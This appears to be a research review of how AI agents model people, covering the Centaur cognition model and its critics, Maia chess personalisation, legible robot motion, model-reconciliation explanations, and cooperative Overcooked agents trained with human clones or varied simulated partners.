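Centaur might barely use the description of the task. People's choices often follow simple patterns, such as repeating the last one, and a model could use these patterns without knowing what the choices were about. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) tested this on four of the tasks that Centaur predicted best. It replaced the instructions with an order to always answer "J", so a model that followed them would have stopped predicting what people chose. Centaur still predicted people's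 choices better than the specialised models in all four tasks. In two, it did so even when the text contained only the choices. However, its predictions were usually worse than with the full text, so it had been using some of the missing information.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test with eight smaller models trained on the same data. Across 27 experiments, the models kept 84 per cent of their advantage over guessing when the instructions were missing. When Oh and Gobet also hid what participants had seen and what feedback they had received, the models did worse than guessing. This drop largely answers the criticism that such models only continue patterns of choices. But the small loss from removing the instructions confirms that the models make little use of them, which could be a problem for an agent when the rules change.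 If someone tells the cook not to use onions today, such a model may still predict that she will fetch them.

A second criticism is that Centaur's accuracy on single choices may not carry over to longer predictions. In the tests above, Centaur saw everything a person had actually done before it predicted their next choice. To plan ten steps ahead, an agent has to feed the model's own guesses back in, so early errors can affect all later predictions. Binz and colleagues ran such simulations for a game in which players choose repeatedly between two options, and Centaur averaged 54.1 points, close to people's 52.8. However, *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that in the same game, and in a task where the better option changes partway through, Centaur predicted single choices well but did not reproduce the patterns of behaviour these tasks were designed to reveal. In a card-sorting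 test that was new to it, Centaur stuck to old rules far more than people do.

Centaur also lacks some ordinary human limits. In *Science*, O'Grady (2025) describes critics who found that it could recall more digits and respond faster than people can. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that without such limits the model behaves in "wildly implausible" ways when an experimenter makes simple changes to a task. An agent working with people particularly needs to anticipate human limits, since a colleague who has forgotten an instruction will act differently from one who remembers it.

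Centaur is also limited by its use of text. According to *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026), it reads the beginning of a story about a participant and predicts how the story continues. It can therefore capture only behaviour that is recorded in writing. A transcript of the cook's decisions would probably not include that she hesitated or glanced at the plates.

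Training a language model to be an assistant tends to make it worse at predicting what people will do. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) used Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101 with 208,021 participants, to compare *base models*, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions or reason step by step. The further training nearly always made predictions worse. The effect was small on average, but larger in newer models and greatest in experiments on language and reasoning. One likely reason is that developers train assistants to give correct answers, and people often give wrong ones. This also matters for user simulators, the language models that play the user's part when developers test assistants.

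### Data, unfamiliar situations and individuals

The methods need very different amounts of data. The robot in the kitchen needed two steps and a map, while each of the original Maia models needed 12 million games. But a cloned model can be small even if training it takes a lot of data. Oh and Gobet matched their reproduction of Centaur, which has 70 billion parameters, with a model of only 0.6 billion, at least for new participants in familiar experiments. A model of that size is much easier to run inside an agent that has to react quickly.

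Model size matters more in unfamiliar situations. Oh and Gobet also tested their models on 18 experiments that were not in the training data, and the larger models were clearly better. Only three of their fourteen fine-tuned models beat an ordinary 14-billion-parameter language model that had never been trained on Psych-101. Centaur did better, and Binz and colleagues found in their 2026 paper that its training still helped on new tasks in Psych-201.

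Such a model's predictions probably get worse the more a new task differs from those it was trained on. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) found Centaur's simulations useful for a task close to one in its training data, where participants received no feedback and each choice was independent of the last. It recommends using human participants as tasks become less familiar. Few joint tasks are like that one, because a partner's next action usually depends on what has just happened. An agent that infers goals can adapt to a new kitchen more easily, but only if it knows what people might want there and can work out how they would get it.

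An agent can infer what a person wants at the moment within a few steps, but learning how she tends to act takes longer. Researchers first adapted Maia to individual players by fine-tuning it on their games, but this worked only for people who had played about 5,000 games. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, estimate that playing this many games would take about 1,000 hours, and that fewer than 1 per cent of players on the website Lichess have done so. Fine-tuning on 1,000 games made the predictions worse.

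Maia4All needs only 20 games from a new player. Its developers first trained Maia-2 to tell apart a set of *prototype* players, each with a long record of games. For a new player, the system finds the prototype with the most similar play and starts from the list of numbers that represents that prototype's style. It then adjusts only those numbers to fit the new player's 20 games. Accuracy rose from 51.4 to 53.2 per cent, about as much as the older method had gained from 5,000 games.

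This improvement is impressive with so little data, but it is less than two percentage points. Carlson also gave each player a list of numbers to represent style, which added only 0.2 points for players rated above 3000. These models evidently predict chess moves mostly from the position and the player's strength. Individual differences may matter more outside chess, because nearly all chess players are trying to win, while two programmers who ask for the same web scraper may want different libraries.

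Describing a person to a language model seems to help even less. In their study of Psych-201, Binz and colleagues gave models participants' age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results where available. This made almost no difference to how well the models predicted individuals, even in studies of development, where age is known to affect behaviour. An assistant may therefore learn more from a few of a user's past decisions than from a profile of her, although nobody has compared the two on the same task. It is also unclear whether a person's decisions in one kind of task help predict what she will do in another. Neither Psych-101 nor Psych-201 follows the same person across experiments, as Oh and Gobet point out.

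## How can an agent make its own behaviour understandable?

When people watch a robot, they try to work out what it is doing, much as the robot in the kitchen worked out what the cook wanted. A robot can help them by choosing movements that lead them to the right conclusion, but first it needs a model of what they would conclude from each movement.

Explanations in words also have to suit the person who receives them. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* points out that a doctor explains a diagnosis to a colleague in more technical terms than to a patient. Both explanations can be correct, but each would work poorly for the other listener.

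### Predictable and legible motion

*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion, which earlier researchers had often treated as the same thing. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, and *legible* if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.

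If there is only one object on a table, a robot that reaches straight for it is both predictable and legible. Dragan and Srinivasa use handwriting to show how behaviour can be one without the other. People make some effort to write legibly for others, but a friend reading their diary would expect their usual scrawl.

When a robot reaches straight for one of two objects that are close together, an observer cannot tell at first which one it is reaching for. The robot can make its goal clear sooner by bending its path away from the other object. But an observer who already knew the goal would not expect the robot to take this longer path.

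To calculate how legible a path is, Dragan and Srinivasa assume that observers expect the robot to be efficient. The designer chooses a cost, such as the length of the path, and the observer treats costlier paths as exponentially less likely, as in the noisily rational model. The probability that the observer gives to each goal is then approximately:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−detour)

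The detour is the extra cost the robot would have incurred if this were its goal. It equals the cost of the path so far, plus the lowest cost of continuing to the goal, minus the lowest cost of getting there from the starting point.

Suppose a robot's hand starts at (0, 0), with one cup at (3, 4) and another at (−3, 4), and paths are judged by their length. Both cups are 5 units away. The hand moves one unit straight towards the right-hand cup, which is now 4 units away, so the total path to it is still 5 units and there is no detour. The left-hand cup is now 4.82 units away, so reaching it would take 5.82 units in total, a detour of 0.82. An observer who thought at the start that the hand was equally likely to be going for either cup now gives the right-hand cup a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−0.82), or 0.69.

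If the hand instead moves one unit sideways, to (1, 0), it adds 0.47 units to the path to the right-hand cup and 1.66 to the path to the left-hand one. Because the detour is much longer for the left-hand cup, the probability that the right-hand cup is the goal rises to 0.77. However, the path to the right-hand cup is now 5.47 units long instead of 5, so an observer who already knew the goal would consider it only 62 per cent as likely as the direct path.

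A robot has to plan a whole path and not just its first step, so Dragan and Srinivasa average the observer's probability over the journey:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

Here f(t) is a weight that shrinks over time, because people benefit most from knowing the goal early. A rough version of this score averages the probabilities after each of the first four units of movement, using weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The direct path scores 0.83 and the path that starts sideways scores 0.86. The sideways path makes the goal clearer for the first two units, but by the third the direct path is slightly clearer.

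Dragan and Srinivasa's planner starts with the most predictable path and repeatedly adjusts it to raise its legibility score. The resulting paths are exaggerated in the way animators exaggerate a character's movements, although nobody programmed the planner to do this. It exaggerates more when the objects are closer together. If the robot is reaching for the middle of three objects in a row, the straight path is the most legible, because a bend in either direction would suggest that it was reaching for a neighbouring object. The same mathematics can produce motion that is deliberately hard to read.

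### Tests with people

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a person reaching for one of two nearby objects. Some participants drew the path they expected and then rated how well the video matched it on a seven-point scale. On average, they rated the predictable path 0.8 points higher than the legible one.

Other participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. Correct answers scored more the earlier they came, and wrong answers scored nothing. Participants who saw the legible path averaged 6.75, compared with 5.73 for the predictable path and 2.5 for random guessing. The differences in ratings and scores were both in the direction the theory predicted, but the type of path explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in each.

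The theory failed in one respect, because people did not find HERB's predictable path any more expected than its legible one. Dragan and Srinivasa then asked five new people how they thought HERB would reach for the object, and got five different answers. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object if it reached straight ahead. Another expected HERB to move one joint at a time, and a third expected it to push against the other object for support.

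This is a serious problem for the method, because using the formula requires knowing what the observer considers efficient. Nearly everyone expects a dot on a screen to move in a straight line. For an unfamiliar robot, the designer has to guess what people expect, or the robot has to learn each person's expectations. People might also get used to how the robot moves, but Dragan and Srinivasa's early results suggested that this helps only to a limited extent, especially if the motion is unnatural.

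In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues tested whether legible motion helps people who are working with a robot and not just watching it. Eighteen people prepared tea orders with a robot. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the participant had to work out which one and collect the ingredients for that colour. Each participant worked with predictable, legible and *functional* motion, in an order that varied between participants. Functional motion only had to reach the cup without hitting anything, and could twist and turn on the way.

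In the main test, the possible cups for an order stood close together and far from the robot. Participants identified the right cup in a third less time with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster with legible motion. When the cups were further apart, legible motion made no difference, because a straight reach was already clear enough.

Functional motion was much slower than either. But Dragan and colleagues generated several functional paths for each reach and used the least legible one, so the result is closer to a worst case than to typical performance.

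Recognising the cup sooner did not clearly help people finish sooner. On average, they completed the order faster with legible motion than with predictable motion, but the difference was not statistically significant. Video recordings showed that some participants guessed correctly and then hesitated, looking back at the robot to make sure. Perhaps they would have stopped checking after a few more orders, but the experiment was too short to tell. Twelve of the 18 participants preferred the legible motion.

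Participants also tended to rate the legible motion as *more* predictable than the predictable motion, even though it was less direct. Dragan and colleagues suspected that participants were rationalising, and that the motion came to seem natural because it was easy to work with. They showed videos to 16 other people, who had no cup to identify, and about 70 per cent of their choices favoured the predictable motion. When users say whether a robot behaved as they expected, their answers may therefore reflect how easily they worked with it more than what they expected beforehand.

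A robot could also say "the blue cup". Kambhampati describes a robot that displays its intentions in an augmented-reality headset, which would make exaggerated reaching unnecessary. But motion needs no extra equipment and does not interrupt anyone. Dragan and colleagues left open when a robot should move legibly and when it should speak or gesture instead.

### When exaggeration backfires

The formula doesn't limit how much a robot can exaggerate. In the cup example, the hand could move ten units to the right before turning back. The formula would then give the right-hand cup a probability of 99.6 per cent, but the path would be 18 units long instead of 5, and a real observer would probably think the robot was malfunctioning.

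In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa looked for the point at which exaggeration stops helping. They made seven paths for a dot, each as legible as possible within a set limit on how inefficient it could be, and analysed responses from 297 people. Legibility in practice rose until the limit reached 40 and then levelled off, though they had expected it to fall.

People who saw the most exaggerated path, with a limit of 320, mostly answered at the start or waited until the end, so the scoring could not measure whether the middle of the path had confused them. Dragan and Srinivasa then showed 90 more people the first half of a path and asked where the dot was going. People were more confident and more often right with the moderately exaggerated path than with the direct or extreme one. Those who saw the extreme path also believed more strongly that the dot was heading for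 neither object.

Their solution was to cap the cost of the path. This stops the robot from taking very inefficient paths, but the formula still assumes that the observer never considers that the robot might be doing something other than pursuing one of the goals they have in mind. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) adds this possibility as an extra hypothesis, under which every path is equally likely. When the robot's path makes little sense for any of the goals the observer has in mind, this hypothesis becomes the best explanation.

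A similar change to the cup example shows the effect. Suppose the observer compares exp(−detour) for each cup with a fixed value of 0.05 for "something else". Moving one unit sideways still gives the right-hand cup a higher probability than moving one unit straight ahead (0.72 against 0.67), but moving two units sideways gives it a lower probability than moving two units straight ahead (0.80 against 0.83). After four units sideways, the observer thinks the robot probably wants neither cup. So the right amount of exaggeration depends on how readily the observer would conclude that the robot is doing something else.

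Sreedharan and colleagues tested this with pictures of an office robot that might be fetching coffee or mail. They told participants that it might also have other tasks, and added a plant and a bin to the scene. One path went so far to the side that, under the rules participants had read, the robot could no longer reach the mail. By the older definition of legibility, this path was strong evidence that the robot was fetching coffee. But 27 of 30 people said it was going for neither. When the robot took a path that people would expect, 28 of 31 correctly said coffee.

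The instructions gave participants reason to consider other goals, so the effect might be weaker when people know the robot has only two jobs. It could also be weaker if people know the robot is trying to signal its goal, because they might then interpret a strange detour as a signal. To do so, however, they would have to reason about what the robot expects them to infer.

People also seem to judge a path by what else the robot could have done. In another of the team's experiments, 22 people rated how surprising they found the same kind of detour on two maps. The average rating was 8.2 out of 10 on the map with more good routes to the goal, and 7.6 on the other. The difference and the sample were both small, but the result suggests that a robot cannot work out how odd its path looks only from how far it strays from the expected one.

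### When the observer has the wrong map

A legible path shows observers the robot's goal, but sometimes they already know the goal and are wrong about something else. For example, the commander of the search-and-rescue robot knows where it is going but doesn't know that debris has blocked the shortest route.

Kambhampati treats confusing behaviour as the result of a mismatch between the agent's model of its own goals, abilities and surroundings and the person's model of the agent. The agent has to estimate the person's model, including where she thinks it can go. A third model, of the person's own goals and abilities, matters when the agent is trying to help her.

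The robot could clear away the debris and take the route the commander expects. This behaviour is *explicable*, meaning that it is close to the plan a person would expect given their beliefs about the agent. Those beliefs may be false, whereas the usual definition of predictable motion assumes that the observer is right about the robot and its surroundings. To find an explicable plan, the agent weighs the time and effort a plan takes against how far it differs from the plan the person expects. Clearing the debris may take a long time, and if the debris is too heavy, the robot cannot take the expected route.

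The robot's other choice is to take the detour and tell the commander that debris has blocked the shortest route. Kambhampati calls this kind of explanation *model reconciliation*, which means correcting the fewest beliefs a person needs changed for the agent's plan to make sense. The robot could send its entire updated map, but the commander would then have to find the one change that mattered. To find the smallest explanation, the agent can search as follows:

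1. It starts with its estimate of what the person believes and lists every difference from its own model.
2. It tries correcting these differences, first one at a time and then in combination.
3. For each set of corrections, it works out which plan would now look best to the person.
4. It stops at the smallest set that makes its actual plan look best.

The programmer thinks her assistant changes only the file she names, so it might need to tell her only that it removed a function from another file.

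Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, let a planner mix the two approaches. It considers only plans that would look best to the person after an explanation, and chooses the one that minimises:

number of corrections + α × (cost of the plan − cost of the cheapest plan)

The number α sets how much weight the agent gives to avoiding extra work. If α is zero, the agent chooses the plan that needs the least explaining. If α is high, it chooses the plan that requires the least work and explains as much as necessary.

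In their version of the rescue problem, the robot has to photograph a location in a damaged building. Rubble blocks the route the commander expects, but collapsed walls have opened a shortcut. The robot can take the shortcut if it reports two new openings and the blocked passage. Or it can report only the blocked passage and take a third route, which looks best on the commander's corrected map but requires the robot to clear some rubble. The expected route is impossible, so even the most explicable plan needs a short explanation.

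Chakraborti and colleagues report average costs for the plans in their user study. The averages come from different maps, but treating them as three options in a single problem shows how the trade-off works:

| Plan | Corrections | Cost | Total to minimise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 | 1 + 3α |
| What the person expects | 0 | 16 | 10.5α |

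With these numbers, the robot should do what the person expects if α is below about 0.13, and choose the plan that takes the least work and explain it if α is above 0.5. Between those values, the compromise is best. A robot with a poor radio link would have a low α, because each correction is hard to send compared with doing the extra work.

In the study, 27 people played the commander. Each saw 12 maps and judged whether the robot's route was the best available. They could ask for an explanation, but lost points for doing so. They asked less often when the route was the best one on their own map. However, they asked about compromise plans roughly as often as about the plans that were best on the robot's map, since both looked wrong to someone with the old map. Compromising therefore made explanations shorter but didn't make people ask for them less often.

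People asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the route was the best one on their map. The penalty for a wrong judgement encouraged caution, but Chakraborti and colleagues also point out that people are not the perfect planners the method assumes them to be. A person may have all the facts and still not see that a route is best. The formula includes the robot's effort to give an explanation but not the person's effort to understand it.

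The search can also be slow. When the two models differed in ten ways, planning took between 53 seconds and 93 minutes on the team's simulated test problems. And the agent has to know what the person believes before it can correct anything. In a rescue, the agent can reasonably guess that the person believes the map they both started with. A programmer's beliefs about her coding assistant are much harder to write down, and the assistant would have to infer many of them from how she uses it.

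### People who act on what they think the agent wants

The commander can wait for an explanation, but a partner working on a task with the agent may act immediately on her own interpretation of its behaviour. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, argue that the agent should account for that interpretation when it plans. In their example, a person and an agent need both a hydrant and a fire extinguisher to put out a fire, and they can watch each other but not talk. The hydrant is closer to the person than the extinguisher is.

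An agent that assumes its human partner will go to the nearest tool makes the longer trip to the extinguisher, and the fire is out after 12 steps. If she is watching the agent, it can head for the hydrant instead. She sees this and fetches the extinguisher, and they finish in 9 steps.

Yu and colleagues built an agent that could do this in three stages. They first collected games from 190 people and used behaviour cloning to imitate how people move towards a goal. This model predicted 79 per cent of moves in games it had not seen, compared with 45 per cent for a model that assumed people take the shortest path. Next, they assumed that people interpret an agent's moves as if it moved like a typical person, and update their beliefs about its goal with Bayes' rule. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the agent with a simulated partner that interpreted its moves this way and responded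 to them.

The researchers checked the model of people's beliefs by training other agents with a bonus for making their goal easy to infer. They call these agents explicable, though Dragan and Srinivasa call this property legibility. Three hundred people saw four to eight moves and guessed which of two goals the agent was heading for. They were right only 55 to 60 per cent of the time when the agent was trained without this bonus, even if it took the shortest path. They were right more than 70 per cent of the time when the agent was trained on the more realistic model of people's beliefs.

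In the main experiment, 400 people each played 30 games with one of five agents on an eight-by-eight grid. A pair scored if both players reached the same type of goal without colliding, and people had to work out for themselves which goal the agent was heading for. The agent trained with the partner that interpreted its moves did significantly better than all the others, including one trained with a partner that moved like a person but ignored the agent. So training that allowed for people's beliefs about the agent worked better than training that only predicted their movements.

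This benefit depends on people watching the agent. In simulations with a partner who interpreted the agent's moves, the agent that allowed for beliefs scored 0.77, while the one trained with an inattentive partner scored 0.66. With an inattentive partner, the first scored 0.58 and the second 0.63. People in the experiment had little to do except watch the agent and move. A busy nurse or driver might behave more like the inattentive partner, and an agent that didn't rely on being watched would then serve them better.

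### What people learn about an AI over time

People who use an AI for weeks learn what it does well and where it fails. In 2019, Gagan Bansal and colleagues described how an update that makes the AI more accurate can still make the person and the AI perform worse together, because the AI no longer behaves as the person expects.

Suppose an AI gets 80 out of 100 cases right, and all its mistakes are in one recognisable group of 20. Its user has learned to handle those herself and always gets them right, so together they get all 100. An update then raises the AI's accuracy to 90, but its ten mistakes are now among the 80 cases she leaves to it. If she carries on as before, the team gets 90 right, ten fewer than before the update. She could recover the loss if she knew where the new mistakes were, but she can't learn that from the accuracy figure.

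Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that a robot could introduce an update gradually. It would explain some of its new abilities and otherwise keep its old, sometimes less efficient behaviour until its user understands the rest. They illustrate the trade-off with a Mars rover that no longer has to empty its store between samples. A Martian observer who has learned an overcautious version of the old routine expects the rover to carry out five other actions, including collecting soil and rock samples, before it takes a photograph, though none of them is necessary. Acting as expected wastes those five actions, while explaining the differences may require up to six corrections, depending on the problem.

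Riedl and Weidmann provide evidence that the user's picture of an AI matters for language models too. People did better with the model, and got better answers from it, when their prompts showed awareness of what it knew. Skill at solving the problems without the model did not predict better answers.

Each person also tended to get better answers on the questions where their prompts showed more of this awareness than usual. A stable trait, such as long experience with chatbots, cannot explain this variation within one person. A simpler explanation is that clear prompts get good answers, whatever the writer was thinking about. The pattern remained when Riedl and Weidmann allowed for the length, readability and spelling of the prompts, but they accept that they cannot establish the cause. This awareness is also hard to measure. Language models scored the prompts, and a single human rater's scores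 were very unreliable.

People who were good at working with the AI gained more from this skill on questions the model tended to get right by itself, so their advantage did not come mainly from correcting its mistakes. Riedl and Weidmann expect this skill to become more valuable as models improve, but their data come from GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, both far behind current models.

They also reanalysed an experiment in which 1,621 people either worked alone or received an AI's advice with an explanation, but could not ask it anything. The advice helped when the AI was right, but on every question the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than those working alone. The explanations evidently did not help people recognise when to distrust the AI's answer.

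## In cooperative games, do agents that model people do better?

In cooperative games, agents that train with a model of people usually make better partners than agents that train only with copies of themselves. But some agents that never learn from human data do at least as well if they train with varied partners or in varied surroundings. Most of the evidence comes from a simple cooking game that Carroll and colleagues based on the video game Overcooked.

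### Practising with an imitation of people

Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving point. Each soup earns the pair 20 points. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stay still or interact with whatever is in front of them.

The experiment used five kitchens:

- Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily bump into each other.
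- Asymmetric Advantages puts the cooks in separate rooms, one closer to the onions and the other closer to the serving point.
- Coordination Ring is a loop, so the cooks block each other unless they go round it in the same direction.
- Forced Coordination also has two rooms, but neither cook can make and serve a soup alone.
- Counter Circuit has a long counter in the middle, and passing onions across it is faster than carrying them round.

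Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and divided them into two sets. They used behaviour cloning on the first set to make a partner for agents to practise with. They used the second set to make a *proxy human*, a learned model that stands in for a person when researchers test agents. The agents therefore never practised with the exact model they were tested with.

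The human-model agent was trained by reinforcement learning. It started with self-play and gradually switched to practising with the clone, because agents that started with a competent clone tended to let it do all the work. One comparison agent used self-play throughout. Another came from *population-based training*, in which several agents (three in this case) practise with one another, and altered copies of the best replace the worst.

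Both rival agents scored very well when paired with agents like themselves. When paired with the proxy human, they struggled to match the score the clone got in their place. The human-model agent did much better with the proxy, though not as well as an agent that had trained with the proxy itself.

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, each of whom played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The human-model agent outscored both rivals in three kitchens and roughly matched the better one in the other two. Overall, the type of agent had a statistically significant effect on scores (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01), and the human-model agent's lead over each rival was also significant. In some kitchens, a person playing with this agent outscored pairs of people.

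The lead over self-play is less certain than it looks from these figures. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games before their analysis, including many in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see what would make it fail. When they put the uncooperative games back, the lead over self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = .06), but the lead over population-based training still was.

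The differences were also smaller with people than with the proxy human. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people learned to work around the self-play agent's habits, which the proxy could not do. In Cramped Room, for example, the agent stuck to one route to the serving point even when someone was blocking it, and people learned to keep clear.

### When the planner got stuck

Carroll and colleagues also built a planner that, unlike the human-model agent, consulted the clone during play. It used the clone to predict its partner's next actions, and searched for its own best actions. This took so much computation that they could test it in only two kitchens.

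The planner did well when it used an exact copy of the proxy human as its model. When it used the clone instead, it often got stuck in a loop and earned few or no points for the rest of the game. To keep the search manageable, the researchers had made both players always choose the same action in the same situation. If each waited for the other to move, the situation stayed the same, so both kept waiting.

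The result shows that an agent can use a fairly good human model in a way that makes small errors very harmful. It does not show that every explicit human model needs such high accuracy, because some randomness would probably have broken many of these loops. Reinforcement learning with the same kind of clone produced a much more robust partner.

### Practising with partners of different skill

The most important counter-evidence comes from Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, trains an agent in three steps:

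1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, starting each from different random settings so that they can develop different conventions.
2. Save a copy of each agent before training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end. This gives 96 partners, from complete beginners to experts.
3. Train a new agent to score as highly as possible with partners drawn at random from this pool. The partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

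The new agent also has a memory, so it can respond to how its partner has played so far.

Strouse and colleagues tested Fictitious Co-Play with 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games with different types of agent. People delivered significantly more soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with agents trained by self-play, in a population of 32 agents, or with a model that imitates people (p < .001 for each). They also preferred it to all three, but the preference over the agent trained with the imitation model was only just significant (p = .047).

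The method needed the beginners and half-trained partners in its training pool. With a proxy human, the full method averaged 10.6 deliveries per game, while a version trained with only the 32 experts averaged 4.7. With untrained partners, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0. The experts-only version also did significantly worse with people. So practising with 32 skilled partners, whose conventions could all differ, did not prepare an agent for someone who played badly.

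The comparison with the human-model agent was not entirely even. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per kitchen, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues, and kept half the data for the proxy human. Their human-model agent then trained with a single clone, while the Fictitious Co-Play agent trained with 96 partners. The experiment therefore shows that a varied set of simulated partners can be better than one imitation of people, but not that it would be better than a similarly varied set of imitations.

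Human data also played a small part in the design of Fictitious Co-Play, though not in its training. Strouse and colleagues chose the size of the pool by testing agents with the proxy human. Average deliveries rose from 8.4 with 4 self-play agents in the pool to 10.6 with 32, then levelled off.

### Does this refute the claim?

The Fictitious Co-Play agent became a good partner without an explicit human model or any recorded human behaviour in its training. This is strong evidence that, at least in these kitchens, agents don't need to model people in either of these two ways.

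But the agent did need to be ready for partners unlike itself. Strouse and colleagues included weak partners in training because people vary in skill, and including them accounted for more than half of the agent's deliveries with the proxy human. In kitchens with two pots, the finished agent also used both almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly preferred one.

If the pool of partners counted as a human model, almost any varied training would too. A more useful question is what happens when people behave in ways that the simulated partners do not.

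### Partners with preferences of their own

Fictitious Co-Play trains every partner in its pool, even the weakest, with rewards only for the game's score, but people may care about other things. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) show this problem in a kitchen where cooks can make onion or tomato soup, but the tomatoes are further away. When they applied Fictitious Co-Play to this kitchen, every partner in the pool learned to make only onion soup. If a person started a tomato soup, the agent trained with these partners added onions, which made the soup worthless.

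Their solution was to give each simulated partner a hidden reward:

hidden reward = w₁ × event₁ + w₂ × event₂ + …

The events include picking up a tomato and delivering a soup, and the weights, w₁, w₂ and so on, are random. A partner with a high weight for tomatoes will fetch them even when onions would earn more points. Yu, Gao and colleagues trained each partner to maximise its hidden reward while playing with an agent that maximised the game's score. They then removed partners that behaved too similarly, added some ordinary ones, and trained the final agent with this mixed pool.

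They also proved that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward can explain it. But in practice, the method covers only preferences about events the designer has listed.

The new agent scored 278 with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pot, while the best of three rivals scored 23. Yu, Gao and colleagues then tested the agents with 60 volunteers, divided among five kitchens. When they asked the volunteers to score as highly as possible, the agents did about equally well in two simple kitchens. The new agent did significantly better in Counter Circuit, and in a kitchen with several kinds of order it scored 383, while the next best scored 324.

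In the kitchen with distant tomatoes, it was the only agent that ever correctly added tomatoes to a pot that already contained some, which it did 1.4 times per game on average. When people preferred onions, it scored about as well as the other agents. It used no recordings of people, so its advantage came from a better assumption, that people may want something other than points.

### Combining simulated partners with human data

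In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) returned to human data, but used it to train a neural network to summarise a player's style in a game as a list of 16 numbers and to imitate the player from that list. By choosing new lists, they could generate new partners, including ones with styles between those of two recorded players.

The network can learn from simulated games, human games or both. To combine them, Liang and colleagues trained it on simulated games, adjusted it with a small number of human games, and then generated partners with styles close to those of real people.

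Eighty people played with nine kinds of agent in Counter Circuit and in a harder version, Multi-strategy Counter, where cooks could use onions or tomatoes and the wrong mixture ruined the soup. The table gives average scores for six of the agents. Simulated partners in the "diverse pool" earned rewards for behaving differently from one another.

| Practice partners | Human data | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
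|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play pool | No | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| Diverse pool | No | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Clone of people | Yes | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Generated from diverse pool | No | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Generated from human games | Yes | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| Generated from both | Yes | 91.1 | 93.1 |

The agent trained with a clone of people beat Fictitious Co-Play in both kitchens, the opposite of what Strouse and colleagues found. However, Fictitious Co-Play's training pool came from 8 self-play agents here, instead of 32. In the original experiment, using 8 agents reduced deliveries with the proxy human by only 14 per cent, so the size of the pool may not explain the whole difference. The two teams also used different learning algorithms and versions of the game.

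Whether human or simulated data worked better depended on the kitchen. The diverse pool was much better than the clone in Counter Circuit and much worse in the harder kitchen. Perhaps simulated partners are less likely to discover the strategies people use when more strategies are possible. In another pool that Liang and colleagues tested, the simulated partners never learned to use tomatoes, and the agents trained on that pool did badly with people in the harder kitchen.

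The agent that combined both kinds of data had the highest average score in each kitchen. But in the harder kitchen, its lead over the plain clone was not statistically significant (p = .426). It also scored only 10 and 5 points more than the agent whose generated partners came entirely from simulation, and Liang and colleagues report no test of those differences. Human data may have helped, but how the partners were generated seems to have mattered too.

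A small amount of human data also helped in a simulation of driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) describes a method called "spiced self-play", which trained agents on roughly 60 years of simulated driving and 30 minutes of recorded human driving. Adding the human data markedly improved the agents' coordination with stand-ins for human drivers. Some of these stand-ins were replays of recorded drivers, which could not react to what the agent did, so the test did not show whether people and the agent would adapt well to each other.

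The team chess programs that Hamade and colleagues paired with Maia had an exact model of their partner, as did the kitchen agent that practised with the proxy human itself. The chess programs' success so far does not show how much of the benefit would remain with a real person, or whether practising with a varied pool of weak chess programs would have prepared them equally well.

### Looking for difficult partners

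An agent that practises with random partners may spend most of its time with ones it already handles well. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) added an adversary that looks for partners the agent handles badly.

An adversary that simply tried to lower the team's score would choose useless partners. When Chaudhary and colleagues tried this, it found partners that did things like standing still in a corner. They therefore had it maximise *regret*:

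regret = partner's score with a copy of itself − partner's score with the agent

Suppose one partner scores 100 with a copy of itself and 40 with the agent, while another scores zero with both. The regret is 60 for the first partner and zero for the second, so the adversary chooses the first, which the agent can learn from. The adversary also cannot train partners to sabotage the game, because it can only choose among those that a fixed generator, like the one Liang and colleagues built, can produce.

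In a study with 40 people, the resulting agent scored 38 per cent more than the previous best method in Multi-strategy Counter. In Counter Circuit, it was not significantly better than that method or the diverse pool, perhaps because all three were close to the highest possible score.

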